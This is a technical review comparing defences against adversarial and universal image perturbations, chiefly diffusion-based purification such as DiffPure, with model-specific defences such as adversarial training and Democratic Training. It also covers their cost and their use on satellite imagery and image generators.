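The 23.7% on CIFAR-10 is robust accuracy, not the gain from random sampling. In the same tests, accuracy was 71.9% when the attacker didn't know the noise, and 59.3% when that attacker averaged gradients over 15 runs. On ImageNet under BPDA, the corresponding figures were 63.7% and 59.0%, compared with 29.5% when the noise was fixed. These tests probably overstate what the randomness contributes, because the attacks took only 40 steps. Longer attacks by other groups reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 46% without knowledge of the noise.

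*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* describes a similar test that gives the attacker the random numbers in stages. With DDIM, an attacker who knew the noise added at the start could remove nearly all robustness, because the rest of the process is deterministic. With random sampling, much of the robustness remained until the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. Liu and Wei cite a final accuracy of 16.8% from this work.

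*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* argues that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness to evade the most effective attack directions, and that they can be weak at removing perturbations. As evidence, it plots the classifier's loss for 128 CIFAR-10 images along two attack paths. The loss rises steeply along the path of an attacker who knows the random noise, and much less along the path of an attacker who averages over it. An adversarially trained network tends to have a fairly flat loss in every direction.

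Liu and Wei found that perturbations computed for the same image under two different draws were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08. A perturbation averaged over 15 draws had a similarity of 0.17 to the best one for a particular draw. When Liu and Wei computed a perturbation for one draw and tested it on another, accuracy was 77.4%.

They explain these results with a geometric model in which, near each image, an attack succeeds once its component along one direction exceeds a threshold. To test the model on an undefended classifier, they gradually turned random perturbations towards the adversarial direction at constant length. Accuracy dropped sharply at a certain angle for most images, as the model predicts. Behind the purifier, accuracy fell as an attack's similarity to the best perturbation for the draw increased, but their data include no attacks with similarities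 between 0.2 and 1.

Both studies treat accuracy with fixed noise as the purifier's actual ability to remove perturbations. Liu and Wei attribute the rest to gradient masking, where a defence looks strong because the attacker's gradients are poor. That seems too harsh when the defender draws fresh noise each time. An attacker who can't predict the draw has to find a perturbation that works on average, and averaged gradients point towards one. Those gradients may be noisy, but the attacker also faces a real obstacle because no single perturbation suits every draw.

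The randomness of the noise matters even more for a UAP, which has to work on many images as well as many draws. The fixed-noise results assume that the attacker knows the noise, which a UAP attacker normally doesn't. But if a purifier applied the same noise to every image, an attacker who learned that noise could fit a UAP to it.

### DiffPure at different settings

Nie and colleagues varied $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under three image-specific attacks. Clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best values of $t^*$ were 0.075 for perturbations limited in each pixel value and 0.1 for those limited in Euclidean length. Their main tests swap these two values, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

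The third attack, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of adding a pattern, and removing it required the highest level, 0.15. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that StAdv changes the images most. Another possible reason is that a slightly warped photograph still looks like a photograph, so the denoiser corrects it less.

The best setting also depends on the task. For a classifier that only detects whether a face has glasses, Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 93.87% at $t^*$ = 0.4 and 93.77% at 0.5. Glasses are apparently easy to recognise even after the purifier has redrawn much of the face. A defender with such a task could hide more of a UAP than one who has to distinguish a thousand kinds of object.

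A separate comparison held $t^*$ at 0.1 and changed the sampling method.

| Sampling method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random denoising (DiffPure) | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Deterministic denoising | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Random steps using only the score for noise-free images | 87.36% | 38.54% |

Later attacks with better gradients removed most of the gap between the first two methods. Nie and colleagues suggest that the third does badly because a score function for noise-free images works poorly on noisy inputs.

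The number of denoising steps also matters. At the same noise level, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a clean accuracy of 85.94% and a robust accuracy of 47.27% with 100 random steps, 81.45% and 45.21% with 20 steps, and 49.51% and 21.78% with 5 steps. With too few steps, the purifier itself evidently does serious damage to the image.

### Smoothed, redirected or reversed

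The distances and compression rates describe a whole image with one number, whereas *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps the purifier's response at every pixel value. For each photograph, the authors average ten purified copies as a baseline. They randomly add or subtract 16/255 at every position in the photograph, purify the result ten times and average the outputs. They do this for five random patterns. If the averaged output at a position stays within 2/255 of the baseline all five times, they count the position as purified. If it always moves in the same direction, although the input moved both ways, they count it as smoothed. They call every other position sensitive, meaning that an attacker can still influence it.

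In the maps for diffusion purifiers, more positions are smoothed than purified. The paper concludes that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often suppresses or redirects it.

Part of this result may come from the purifier's randomness. The ImageNet distances that Liu and Wei measured correspond to a typical change of about 10/255 per pixel value. If most of that change varies between runs, as it did on CIFAR-10, two averages of ten runs would typically differ by about 4/255 even for identical inputs, which is twice the threshold. All five comparisons share one baseline, which by chance alone would be the highest or lowest of the six averages at a third of all positions. At those positions, the output would seem to move consistently in one direction. Using the same random numbers for every copy would remove this problem.

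### Coarse patterns and colour

The Gaussian calculation predicted that fine stripes would nearly vanish and broad ones would survive. A weakness of DiffPure fits this prediction. Nie and colleagues write that the method can't defend against colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours. An even colour cast is the coarsest possible pattern, so according to the formula it should remain almost unchanged. The blur-based attack by Kassis and colleagues also fits the prediction.

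*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested whether image-specific perturbations of 4/255, computed through a low-compute surrogate purifier, transfer to a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure.

| Surrogate used to compute the perturbation | Photographs misclassified behind DiffPure |
|---|---|
| None (clean photographs) | 4.8% |
| Classifier alone, no purifier | 6.0% |
| Filter averaging 5 × 5 pixels | 7.4% |
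| Diffusion purifier with three denoising steps | 63.6% |

The averaging filter removes most fine detail, so perturbations that work through it must have substantial coarse structure. These perturbations fooled the classifier on every photograph after filtering and on 51.4% of photographs with no purifier. After DiffPure, they caused hardly more errors than purification alone, which suggests that coarse structure is not enough for a perturbation to survive DiffPure.

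A real denoiser may remove coarse shapes because they don't fit the scene, an effect the Gaussian formula can't represent. The shapes may also have survived without affecting the classifier, since it receives a sharp picture after DiffPure and a blurred one after the filter. The test counts only errors, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The 63.6% figure does show that an attacker can use a much simpler diffusion purifier to find perturbations that survive DiffPure.

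### The corresponding measurement for a UAP

For a UAP, the second bracket is easier to study than for an image-specific perturbation, because the pattern is the same on every photograph. With the same noise for the clean and the attacked copy of a photograph, a researcher could subtract one purified image from the other instead of only comparing their labels. Averaging the differences over thousands of photographs and draws would cancel most of the effects peculiar to each photograph and leave the part of the pattern that survives everywhere. Dividing this average by the original pattern, separately at each spatial frequency $k$ that the pattern contains, would give

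$$g(k)=\frac{\mathbb E_{x,\omega}\big[\hat D_{x,\omega}(k)\big]}{\hat v(k)},\qquad D_{x,\omega}=P(x+v,\omega)-P(x,\omega),$$

where the hats denote Fourier transforms. The researcher could then compare $g(k)$ directly with the surviving shares that the Gaussian formula predicts.

Measuring the compression rate of the UAP itself would also be useful. If the rate were 0.147, as Liu and Wei found for random noise on ImageNet, a pattern of strength 10/255 would reach the classifier at about 1.5/255. The rate could be much higher for a pattern made of photograph-like shapes.

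Finally, the researcher could add the averaged remainder to purified clean photographs and count how many labels change. If about as many change as when photographs with the UAP are purified, the damage would come from a weakened copy of the pattern. If far fewer change, most of the damage would come from the denoiser turning the pattern into false details that differ from photograph to photograph.

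## Denoisers compared with defences fitted to one model

A defender who knows which classifier needs protection can train that classifier, or an add-on for it, to withstand UAPs. Unlike DiffPure, such a defence can't be reused unchanged on other classifiers, but it should preserve more accuracy or need less computation. The hardest test is a new pattern that an attacker computes after the defence is in place.

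### Learning from a stock of patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the simplest defence of this kind in the paper that introduced UAPs. They computed ten patterns for VGG-F and fine-tuned the network for five passes through the training images, adding one of the ten at random to about half of the images. A new pattern computed for the fine-tuned network had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% for the original network. After a second round with ten fresh patterns, the ratio rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never got it below 76.2%. This is probably because every network has many UAPs that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

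In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) left the classifier unchanged and trained a small network, the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN), to correct the classifier's inputs. They passed clean and attacked images through the PRN and then the classifier, and adjusted the PRN until the classifier gave each image the label it had given the clean original. This required the classifier's gradients but no true labels. Computing hundreds of UAPs would have taken too long, so they also made synthetic ones by adding together random amounts of real ones.

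A separate detector examines what the PRN removed from an image. If it finds signs of a UAP, the classifier receives the corrected image; otherwise it receives the original. Most clean images should therefore keep all their detail, whereas DiffPure regenerates every image.

Akhtar and colleagues report success rates of up to 97.5% on unseen images and patterns, and a PRN trained for one network protected another about as well. But the real patterns they trained on all came from the 2016 algorithm. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), the paper behind GD-UAP, reports that the PRN did very poorly on GoogLeNet against a GD-UAP pattern, and that several simple image transformations did better. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest keeping the PRN secret, because an attacker who had it could compute gradients through both networks and make stronger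 patterns, though they expect their detector to catch these. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to have secrets that are easily replaced, but a whole trained network is a much larger secret than those.

Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, correct signals inside the classifier. If a pattern $r$ reaches a convolutional filter with weights $W$, the filter's output changes by an amount $e$ that satisfies

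$$\|e\|_\infty\le\|W\|_1\,\|r\|_\infty .$$

Filters with large total weights can pass on the most disturbance. In a test, removing the disturbance from the more exposed half of the first-layer filters raised CaffeNet's accuracy on attacked photographs from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on clean ones. GoogLeNet and VGG-16 recovered almost as completely.

That test used the clean photographs, which a real defender doesn't have. Borkar and colleagues therefore train small "regeneration units" to reconstruct the signals of the exposed filters in up to six layers, without changing the classifier's own weights. Units trained on patterns from the 2016 algorithm also worked against NAG, GAP and SPGD, so they generalised better than the PRN. They report over 10% more restored accuracy than earlier defences. These tests used patterns made for the undefended network.

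### Training against a pattern that keeps changing

A fixed stock of patterns goes out of date as the network learns. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) instead updates the pattern throughout training, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

On each mini-batch, the defender first adjusts the universal pattern to raise the loss, then adjusts the network's weights to lower it. This doubles the training time. Because a universal pattern depends little on any particular image, the order of the two updates should hardly matter. A faster version therefore computes both from the same gradient pass, which removes almost all the extra time. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 93.5% clean accuracy and 86.1% robust accuracy against universal perturbations. DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10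 is between 89% and 91%.

*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) keeps a separate pattern for each class during training. At 8/255, this raised robust accuracy by 3 points over the earlier method and improved clean accuracy. The UAP attack lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, and the paper calls the network "almost immune". Shared adversarial training (2019) computes one perturbation for each small group of images, which places it between universal and ordinary adversarial training.

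These results are strong, but they depend on the attack used in the test. Xu and Singh could prove hardly any robustness for a network trained against UAPs.

### Repairing a finished network without computing UAPs

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the observation that a UAP seems to let a few features dominate the network. They convert the activations of a layer into shares $p_k$ that sum to 1 and calculate the entropy,

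$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In a late layer of ResNet-50, entropy averaged about 7.1 for clean photographs and 5.6 for photographs with a targeted UAP.

The repair method perturbs each training image in a way that lowers this entropy, then fine-tunes the network to label the perturbed image correctly. It requires the network's weights and clean images amounting to at most 5% of the network's training set. It doesn't require computing any UAPs or knowing which label an attacker might choose. Repairing ResNet-50 took 8 minutes on one graphics card, and the average over seven networks was 19 minutes.

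Sun and colleagues then ran the most important test, computing new UAPs on the repaired networks. Each table cell lists robust accuracy, then the targeted success rate.

| Network and images | Before repair | Old patterns after repair | New patterns after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.4%, 71.4% | 61.7%, 0.2% | 48.0%, 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 6.7%, 70.1% | 43.1%, 7.7% | 34.4%, 28.8% |
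| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 19.5%, 58.4% | 54.9%, 0.4% | 49.1%, 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 3.5%, 99.7% | 89.4%, 0.4% | 65.5%, 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech-101 | 5.9%, 84.2% | 71.5%, 1.8% | 38.5%, 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 23.6%, 78.4% | 78.6%, 4.8% | 55.9%, 36.9% |

The repair almost eliminates the old attack and lowers clean accuracy by about 2 points. New patterns restore some of the attack's success, including nearly half of its original targeted success on Caltech-101, but attackers do clearly worse than before the repair. There is still no comparable test of a diffusion purifier.

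Another experiment casts doubt on the entropy explanation. Sun and colleagues changed the attack so that it also kept entropy high. At a moderate setting, entropy was 7.07, about the same as for clean photographs, and targeted success on the unrepaired ResNet-50 was 75.9%, compared with 76.4% for the ordinary attack. A UAP evidently doesn't need low entropy to work. The repair still cut the success rate of these patterns to about 0%, so it must suppress something else as well. Sun and colleagues call this an advanced adaptive attack, but the attacker apparently computed the patterns on the original network, which makes the test weaker than the one in the table.

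For untargeted UAPs, the repair lowered the average fooling ratio from 90.7% to 30.0%. On the three ImageNet networks, the ratios after repair were 26.7%, 55.9% and 40.8%, an average of 41%. Zhang and colleagues measured a fooling ratio of about 38% with DiffPure as the defence and UAPs of the same strength. The networks and methods differ, so one can conclude only that the repair shows no obvious advantage over the denoiser here.

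Sun and colleagues also made a direct comparison with other defences, including DensePure, which denoises an image several times with different random noise and takes a majority vote, and TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Targeted success rate | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 69.3% | 2.8% | −2 points |
| Fine-tuning on ten UAPs, target label known | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0.0 |
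| Selective feature regeneration | 46.8% | 1.1% | −2.2 |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 |
| DensePure | 80.2% | 1.0% | −12.1 |

The published figures don't settle whether DensePure, the denoiser, or Democratic Training, the fitted defence, restores more correct answers. DensePure has the higher reported average on attacked images, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images more, by 12.1 points. The seven networks averaged 83% on clean images before any defence, so DensePure would score about 70% on clean images, ten points lower than on attacked ones. The TRADES figures have the same problem. Perhaps the averages for DensePure and TRADES cover only the easier image collections. If those are sign language, satellite images and CIFAR-10, Democratic Training would be ahead of DensePure, because it averages about 85% on them.

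### Purifiers that learn from attacks

Some purifiers don't change the classifier but are trained on adversarial examples. Naseer and colleagues (2020) trained NRP, the purifier in the earlier fooling-ratio tests, on images whose perturbations disrupt the features of a separate, fixed network. NRP is therefore independent of the classifier it protects, though it still depends on the kind of perturbation it was trained on.

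ADBM depends more on a classifier, because its training perturbations come from a classifier's gradients. Li and colleagues make it by fine-tuning an existing diffusion model for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of its original training. When they replaced the classifier-based perturbations with ones that only increase the diffusion model's own loss, the gain in robust accuracy over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.5 points to 1.8. About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from using the classifier.

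ADBM's gain carries over to other classifiers. A vision transformer's accuracy was 25.0% with DiffPure, 28.9% with an ADBM trained on a different network and 30.9% with one trained on the transformer itself. The tests used samples of 512 images, so a difference of two points could be due to chance. Once trained, ADBM seems to transfer between classifiers nearly as well as DiffPure. All these results come from image-specific attacks.

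*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* fine-tunes its denoiser on adversarial examples computed for a ResNet-50. The fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.61% to 68.80%, a gain smaller than the variation between the paper's runs.

### What a model-agnostic purifier still assumes

Even DiffPure, which never sees an adversarial example in training, requires several choices that depend on the images and the classifier. The first is the diffusion model, which must be trained on similar images. Li and colleagues used a published model for CIFAR-10 but had to train their own for house numbers and for two collections based on ImageNet. A defender with medical scans or factory images may also have to train one, which would require a large image collection, whereas Democratic Training needs only a small one.

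Image size also matters. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* applies a model trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, after enlarging the images from 32×32 to 64×64 pixels and choosing a smaller smoothing filter. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 92.54% to 94.31%, so the model was usable without it but not ideal. The noise level also has to suit the images.

The classifier must also handle detail that the denoiser has redrawn. DiffPure lowered clean accuracy by four to five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy fell from 69.49% without a defence to 59.6% with ADBM.

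Protection under attack varies even more. In Li and colleagues' tests, DiffPure had 42.4% robust accuracy with a WideResNet and 25.0% with the vision transformer, on the same images and at the same budget. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* reports 43.89% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and between 27% and 33% for three transformers. A defender can put DiffPure in front of any classifier, but can't assume that results for one classifier apply to another.

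### Running costs

A repaired network runs as fast as the original, whereas a purifier adds computation for every image. The table gives average times per ImageNet photograph from *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, whose experiments ran on RTX 3090 graphics cards.

| Purifier | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|
| DiffPure | 13.3 |
| Lee and Kim | 32.4 |
| GDMP | 62.8 |
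| MimicDiffusion | 146.1 |
| Smoothing and super-resolution, 15 steps | 1.1 |
| The same, 4 steps | 0.4 |

Sun and colleagues repaired ResNet-50 in the time DiffPure takes to purify about 36 photographs, although they used a faster GPU. Purifying a million photographs on one RTX 3090 would take 154 days with DiffPure and about 13 days with the 15-step method. Purification compares better when one purifier protects many classifiers, or when the classifier is so large that even fine-tuning it takes a lot of compute.

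The fast method first averages each pixel's neighbours and then uses a diffusion model to restore a sharp picture. The paper reports 66.87% accuracy on ImageNet under an adaptive attack, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure. The method's speed is well supported, but its robustness isn't, because the paper's code blocks gradients through the smoothing filter and the attack used only the diffusion model's gradients. An attacker could easily write down the filter's gradient by hand, since the filter just averages pixels.

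Li and colleagues obtained a similar saving with DiffPure itself by removing the noise in fewer steps. This works only with deterministic denoising (DDIM). With a single random step, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.58%.

| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random steps | 90.49% | 45.83% | 4.42 |
| 5 deterministic steps | 92.38% | 42.16% | 0.25 |
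| 1 deterministic step | 91.80% | 41.41% | 0.06 |

One denoising step is over 70 times faster but lowers robust accuracy against a strong image-specific attack by about four points. The times include the classifier and apply to images processed one at a time. Running time is thus a weaker objection to diffusion purification than the original timings suggest, at least for small images. The denoiser still needs memory for its 104 million parameters, in addition to the classifier's 267 million.

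### Estimating a reused pattern by averaging

An attacker who adds the same pattern to thousands of photographs also gives the defender thousands of samples of it. The PRN's detector and the entropy measure examine one image at a time, so they make no use of this. Suppose a share $q$ of the incoming photographs carries the pattern $v$, and let $m$ be the average clean photograph. The average of $n$ incoming photographs is then

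$$\bar x=m+q\,v+\text{error},$$

where the error at each pixel value has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt n$ and $s$ is the spread of that value between photographs. If the pattern changes every pixel value by $\xi$, it stands out by two standard deviations at a single pixel value when

$$n=\Big(\frac{2s}{q\,\xi}\Big)^2 .$$

With $\xi=10$ and $s=64$, a quarter of the full range, this takes 164 photographs if all of them carry the pattern, about 16,400 if one in ten does, and 1.6 million if one in a hundred does. Detecting that a pattern is present should take fewer, because the defender can combine evidence from many pixel values. The defender also has to know $m$ accurately, because a change in the mix of incoming photographs, such as more night scenes, would shift the average and could look like a broad, smooth pattern.

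Averaging many images could reveal patterns that a denoiser misses. Broad stripes survive purification in the Gaussian calculation, but thousands of unrelated photographs are very unlikely to share the same stripes in the same place, so stripes that appear in their average probably come from the attack. The defender could then subtract the estimated pattern from the images that carry it. This would restore the original photographs almost exactly, including fine detail, except at pixels that the attack pushed to pure black or white.

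The attacker can respond by switching among $M$ perpendicular patterns, so that the defender needs $M$ times as many photographs for the same margin. A generator such as NAG can supply many patterns. If a pattern also works when subtracted, the attacker could alternate between adding and subtracting it so that the pattern cancels out of the average, though the defender could still look for a direction in which the photographs vary more than usual. The attacker could also rotate or shift the pattern from one photograph to the next, if they had trained it to survive these changes as Xu and Singh did. Averaging therefore suits a service that receives many photographs and can recheck them later, but it doesn't protect the first photographs that arrive with a new pattern.

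## Tests beyond image classification

A diffusion purifier takes and returns an image, so a defender can put it in front of any system that works on images. These systems differ in how much they depend on detail that the denoiser redraws. A classifier can still recognise farmland when a field has lost its texture, but a program that outlines the field needs its edges in the right place. Researchers have tested purifiers against image-specific perturbations on satellite images and image generators, and against a universal pattern on image editing.

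### Satellite and aerial images

Yu and colleagues built a purifier, UAD-RS, that follows DiffPure's procedure but uses a separate diffusion model trained on each collection of satellite or aerial images. They tested it on two collections for scene classification, where a network labels the whole picture, and two for segmentation, where it assigns a land-cover type to every pixel.

They used seven image-specific attacks. FGSM, its iterative version IFGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), Jitter and TPGD use the gradients of the network under attack, while Mixcut and Mixup use those of a surrogate.

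The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on UCM, a collection of aerial photographs in 21 classes. Without an attack or a purifier, the network's accuracy was 96.4%.

| Attack | Attacked images | Attacked images, purified |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.9% | 78.0% |
| IFGSM | 0.0% | 66.5% |
| CW | 0.0% | 66.9% |
| Jitter | 6.3% | 80.5% |
| TPGD | 35.8% | 75.5% |
| Mixcut (surrogate) | 8.3% | 54.2% |
| Mixup (surrogate) | 3.6% | 49.0% |

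Purification helped against every attack but left accuracy 16 to 47 points below accuracy on clean inputs without purification. The purifier itself may cause some of that gap, but Yu and colleagues don't report its effect on clean inputs.

The two surrogate attacks were the most effective after purification, although CW and IFGSM were more effective without it. One possible reason is that a perturbation has to use features many networks share to transfer between them, and such features may be harder for a denoiser to distinguish from real image content. If so, UAPs that transfer well might also be more likely to survive purification. The surrogate attacks may also have changed the images more.

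Purifiers trained on attacked images were competitive with UAD-RS. On UCM with ResNet-18, a denoising network called TGDN was 3 to 7 points behind. On AID, a larger collection of aerial photographs, and also with ResNet-18, the generator-based PSGAN beat UAD-RS by up to 14 points under five of the seven attacks and was behind under the other two, Mixcut and Mixup.

Purification restored most of the segmentation accuracy lost to attacks, even though it redraws detail. On aerial images of Vaihingen, PSPNet labelled 83.6% of pixels correctly without an attack. CW lowered this to 59.2% and Mixcut to 47.7%, and purification raised accuracy to 77.8% and 70.6% respectively. Under FGSM, Jitter and TPGD, accuracy after purification was within two percentage points of accuracy without an attack. However, most pixels lie well inside a building or field, so pixel accuracy is not very sensitive to displaced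 edges.

On satellite images of Zurich, purification lowered accuracy in two cases, from 54.9% to 53.1% for PSPNet under Mixup and from 64.0% to 62.1% for another network under Mixcut. Yu and colleagues suggest that extremely bright pixels in these images may cause uneven denoising.

They choose the noise level automatically. The defender purifies 100 attacked images at each of twelve levels, which correspond to values of $t^*$ from 0.01 to 0.12, and runs the results through the feature-extracting part of the network that needs protection. They then calculate the Fréchet distance between these features and those of clean training images, and keep the level with the smallest distance. (The paper's pseudocode picks the largest, which must be a slip.)

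The purifier's selection step needs the defended network and a sample of attacked images, although Yu and colleagues write that the purifier works without any information from the attacks. The step also assumes that closer features mean better protection. Liu and Wei found no consistent relationship between Fréchet distance and robustness, but they didn't use features from a network trained for the task.

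When Yu and colleagues purified AID images with the diffusion model trained on UCM, ResNet-18's accuracy was 8 to 19 points lower than with a model trained on AID, even though both collections consist of aerial photographs in ordinary colour. The same procedure can be used for classification and segmentation, but a defender may need a new diffusion model for each source of images.

### Photographs used to train an image generator

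Stable Diffusion is a widely used model that generates pictures from text. With DreamBooth, a user can fine-tune it on a few photographs of one person and then generate new pictures of that person. Small perturbations in those photographs can spoil the fine-tuning, so that the model produces distorted faces or the face of someone else.

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, treat such perturbations as attacks on the model, though some of the methods they test, including Anti-DreamBooth, were meant to protect people from imitation. All the perturbations are image-specific. The "universal" in Universal Diffusion Adversarial Purification (UDAP), their purifier, means that it handles several kinds of attack.

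Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image called a latent, which an encoder produces and a decoder turns back into an image. UDAP uses DDIM inversion, which runs deterministic denoising backwards to turn the latent into noise and then forwards to reconstruct it. Zheng and colleagues found that clean images returned almost unchanged, with an average distance of 0.004 from the input. The distance was 0.034 for images perturbed with Anti-DreamBooth, 0.056 for MIST and 0.669 for PID, which targets the encoder.

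They use this difference to clean the image. Starting from the latent of the incoming image $x$, UDAP repeatedly adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\mathcal L=\big\|D\big(p(q(z))\big)-x\big\|_2^2 .$$

The adjustment stops when the loss reaches 0.004, the average for 1,000 clean photographs, or after 100 rounds. Decoding the adjusted latent gives the purified image.

Zheng and colleagues also give a proof that attacked images must reconstruct badly. It assumes that $p$ exactly reverses $q$. But if that were true, the attacked image would also return unchanged, with zero reconstruction error, as in the deterministic case that *Purify++* describes. The measured difference must therefore come from something the proof leaves out, perhaps the encoder and decoder or the small number of steps (ten in each direction), so the method's support comes from the measurements alone.

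To test it, they perturbed photographs of faces, purified them, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results and generated new pictures. The table shows how closely the generated faces matched the real person for photographs from CelebA-HQ. Higher scores are better, and clean photographs without purification scored 0.63. GridPure is another general-purpose diffusion purifier.

| Perturbation | No purifier | DiffPure | GridPure | UDAP |
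|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MIST | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

DiffPure and GridPure raised the score in every case, so a denoiser that uses no information about Stable Diffusion can still remove part of the perturbation. But Zheng and colleagues show examples in which both left visible noise on the photographs. UDAP's lead was largest against MetaCloak, one of two methods designed to withstand purification. For photographs perturbed with MetaCloak, the face detector found no face in 54% of the pictures generated after purification with DiffPure, 48% with GridPure and 24% with UDAP.

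The comparison somewhat favours UDAP because the other two purifiers ran with their default settings, and a different noise level might have suited these photographs better. Zheng and colleagues also checked UDAP on clean photographs, where it lowered the identity score only from 0.63 to 0.62. There is no such figure for DiffPure, so its lower scores could come from either leftover perturbation or facial detail that it redrew.

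UDAP's results also depend on when it stops purifying. On a mixture of clean and attacked photographs, raising the stopping threshold from 0.004 to 0.005, which ends purification earlier, lowered the identity score from 0.63 to 0.28. In another test, unpurified photographs that all carried the perturbation scored 0.40, so stopping too early may be worse than not purifying. At the usual threshold, purifying a photograph took about 3 seconds on eight GPUs.

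Matching the purifier to the type of generator clearly helped, though UDAP worked about as well when the purifier and the attacker used different versions of Stable Diffusion. MetaCloak and Anti-Diffusion were designed to resist purification in general, not UDAP specifically. An attacker who knew about UDAP could add its reconstruction error to their objective and look for perturbations that DDIM inversion reproduces faithfully.

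### A universal pattern that protects its owner

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* uses one pattern to protect all pictures from unwanted editing. The owner adds the pattern before publishing a picture. Anyone who later asks a diffusion model to edit it should get a result that has little to do with the original. In this setting, someone trying to get around the protection would use the purifier to remove the pattern.

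The authors compute the pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 10,000 images and a budget of 10/255. They work with the model's cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt influences the picture. Write $A_\ell(x,t)$ for the output of layer $\ell$ when the model processes image $x$ with prompt $t$. For a target such as "tiger", with picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ and prompt $t_{\text{tar}}$, they minimise the average of

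$$\sum_\ell\big\|A_\ell(x+\delta,t_{\text{tar}})-A_\ell(x_{\text{tar}},t_{\text{tar}})\big\|^2-\sum_\ell\big\|A_\ell(x+\delta,t)-A_\ell(x,t)\big\|^2 .$$

The first sum makes the model process every protected picture as it would the tiger. The second pushes the model's response away from the picture's real content.

The authors then edited 500 test pictures with and without protection. They used LPIPS to measure how much the pattern changed the edited result, where higher values mean stronger protection. They also measured the CLIP similarity between the edited and source pictures, where lower values mean stronger protection. This similarity was 0.744 without the pattern or a purifier. For comparison, the third column gives the lowest LPIPS among seven other protection methods, four of which adapt the perturbation to each picture.

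| Purifier | LPIPS, universal pattern | Lowest LPIPS, other methods | Similarity to source, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.451 | 0.673 |
| JPEG | 0.511 | 0.377 | 0.698 |
| GrIDPure | 0.410 | 0.340 | 0.717 |
| Conditional DiffPure | 0.568 | 0.423 | 0.683 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 0.427 | 0.382 | 0.723 |

The paper calls the pattern robust to purification, meaning that it did better than the alternatives. However, after GrIDPure, an image-specific method with a budget of 16/255 reached an LPIPS of 0.417, slightly better than the universal pattern's 0.410. Purification also weakened the pattern's protection in every case. The pattern lowered the similarity to the source by 0.071 without a purifier, by 0.027 after GrIDPure, and by 0.021 after Noisy Upscaling.

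Some of the apparent protection that remains may come from the purifier itself. A purifier changes the picture, so the edited result will differ from the original edit even if no pattern was ever present. The baseline label-change rate poses the same problem in classification, and the paper has no test with purified, unprotected pictures. The third column gives a rough limit. If a protective perturbation never makes the result more like the original edit, GrIDPure alone accounts for at most 0.340. The universal pattern would then contribute at least 0.07 of its 0.410, and the purifier could account for most of the rest.

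Conditional DiffPure removed the least of the pattern. This is surprising because it receives a text prompt describing the original picture, which the authors regard as an adaptive way to restore the content. One possible reason is that a text-guided denoiser resembles the models the pattern was made to mislead. The pattern also disrupted editing with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, so it might mislead a purifier built on a related model in the same way. An off-the-shelf denoiser without text guidance could have an advantage.

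Protection is also harder than attack in one respect, because the owner has to add the pattern before the editor chooses a purifier. Once a picture is public, an editor can try every purifier in the table and keep the best result, or wait for a new purifier. A newer editing model may also weaken the pattern. On Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, the pattern's LPIPS was 0.467 without any purifier.

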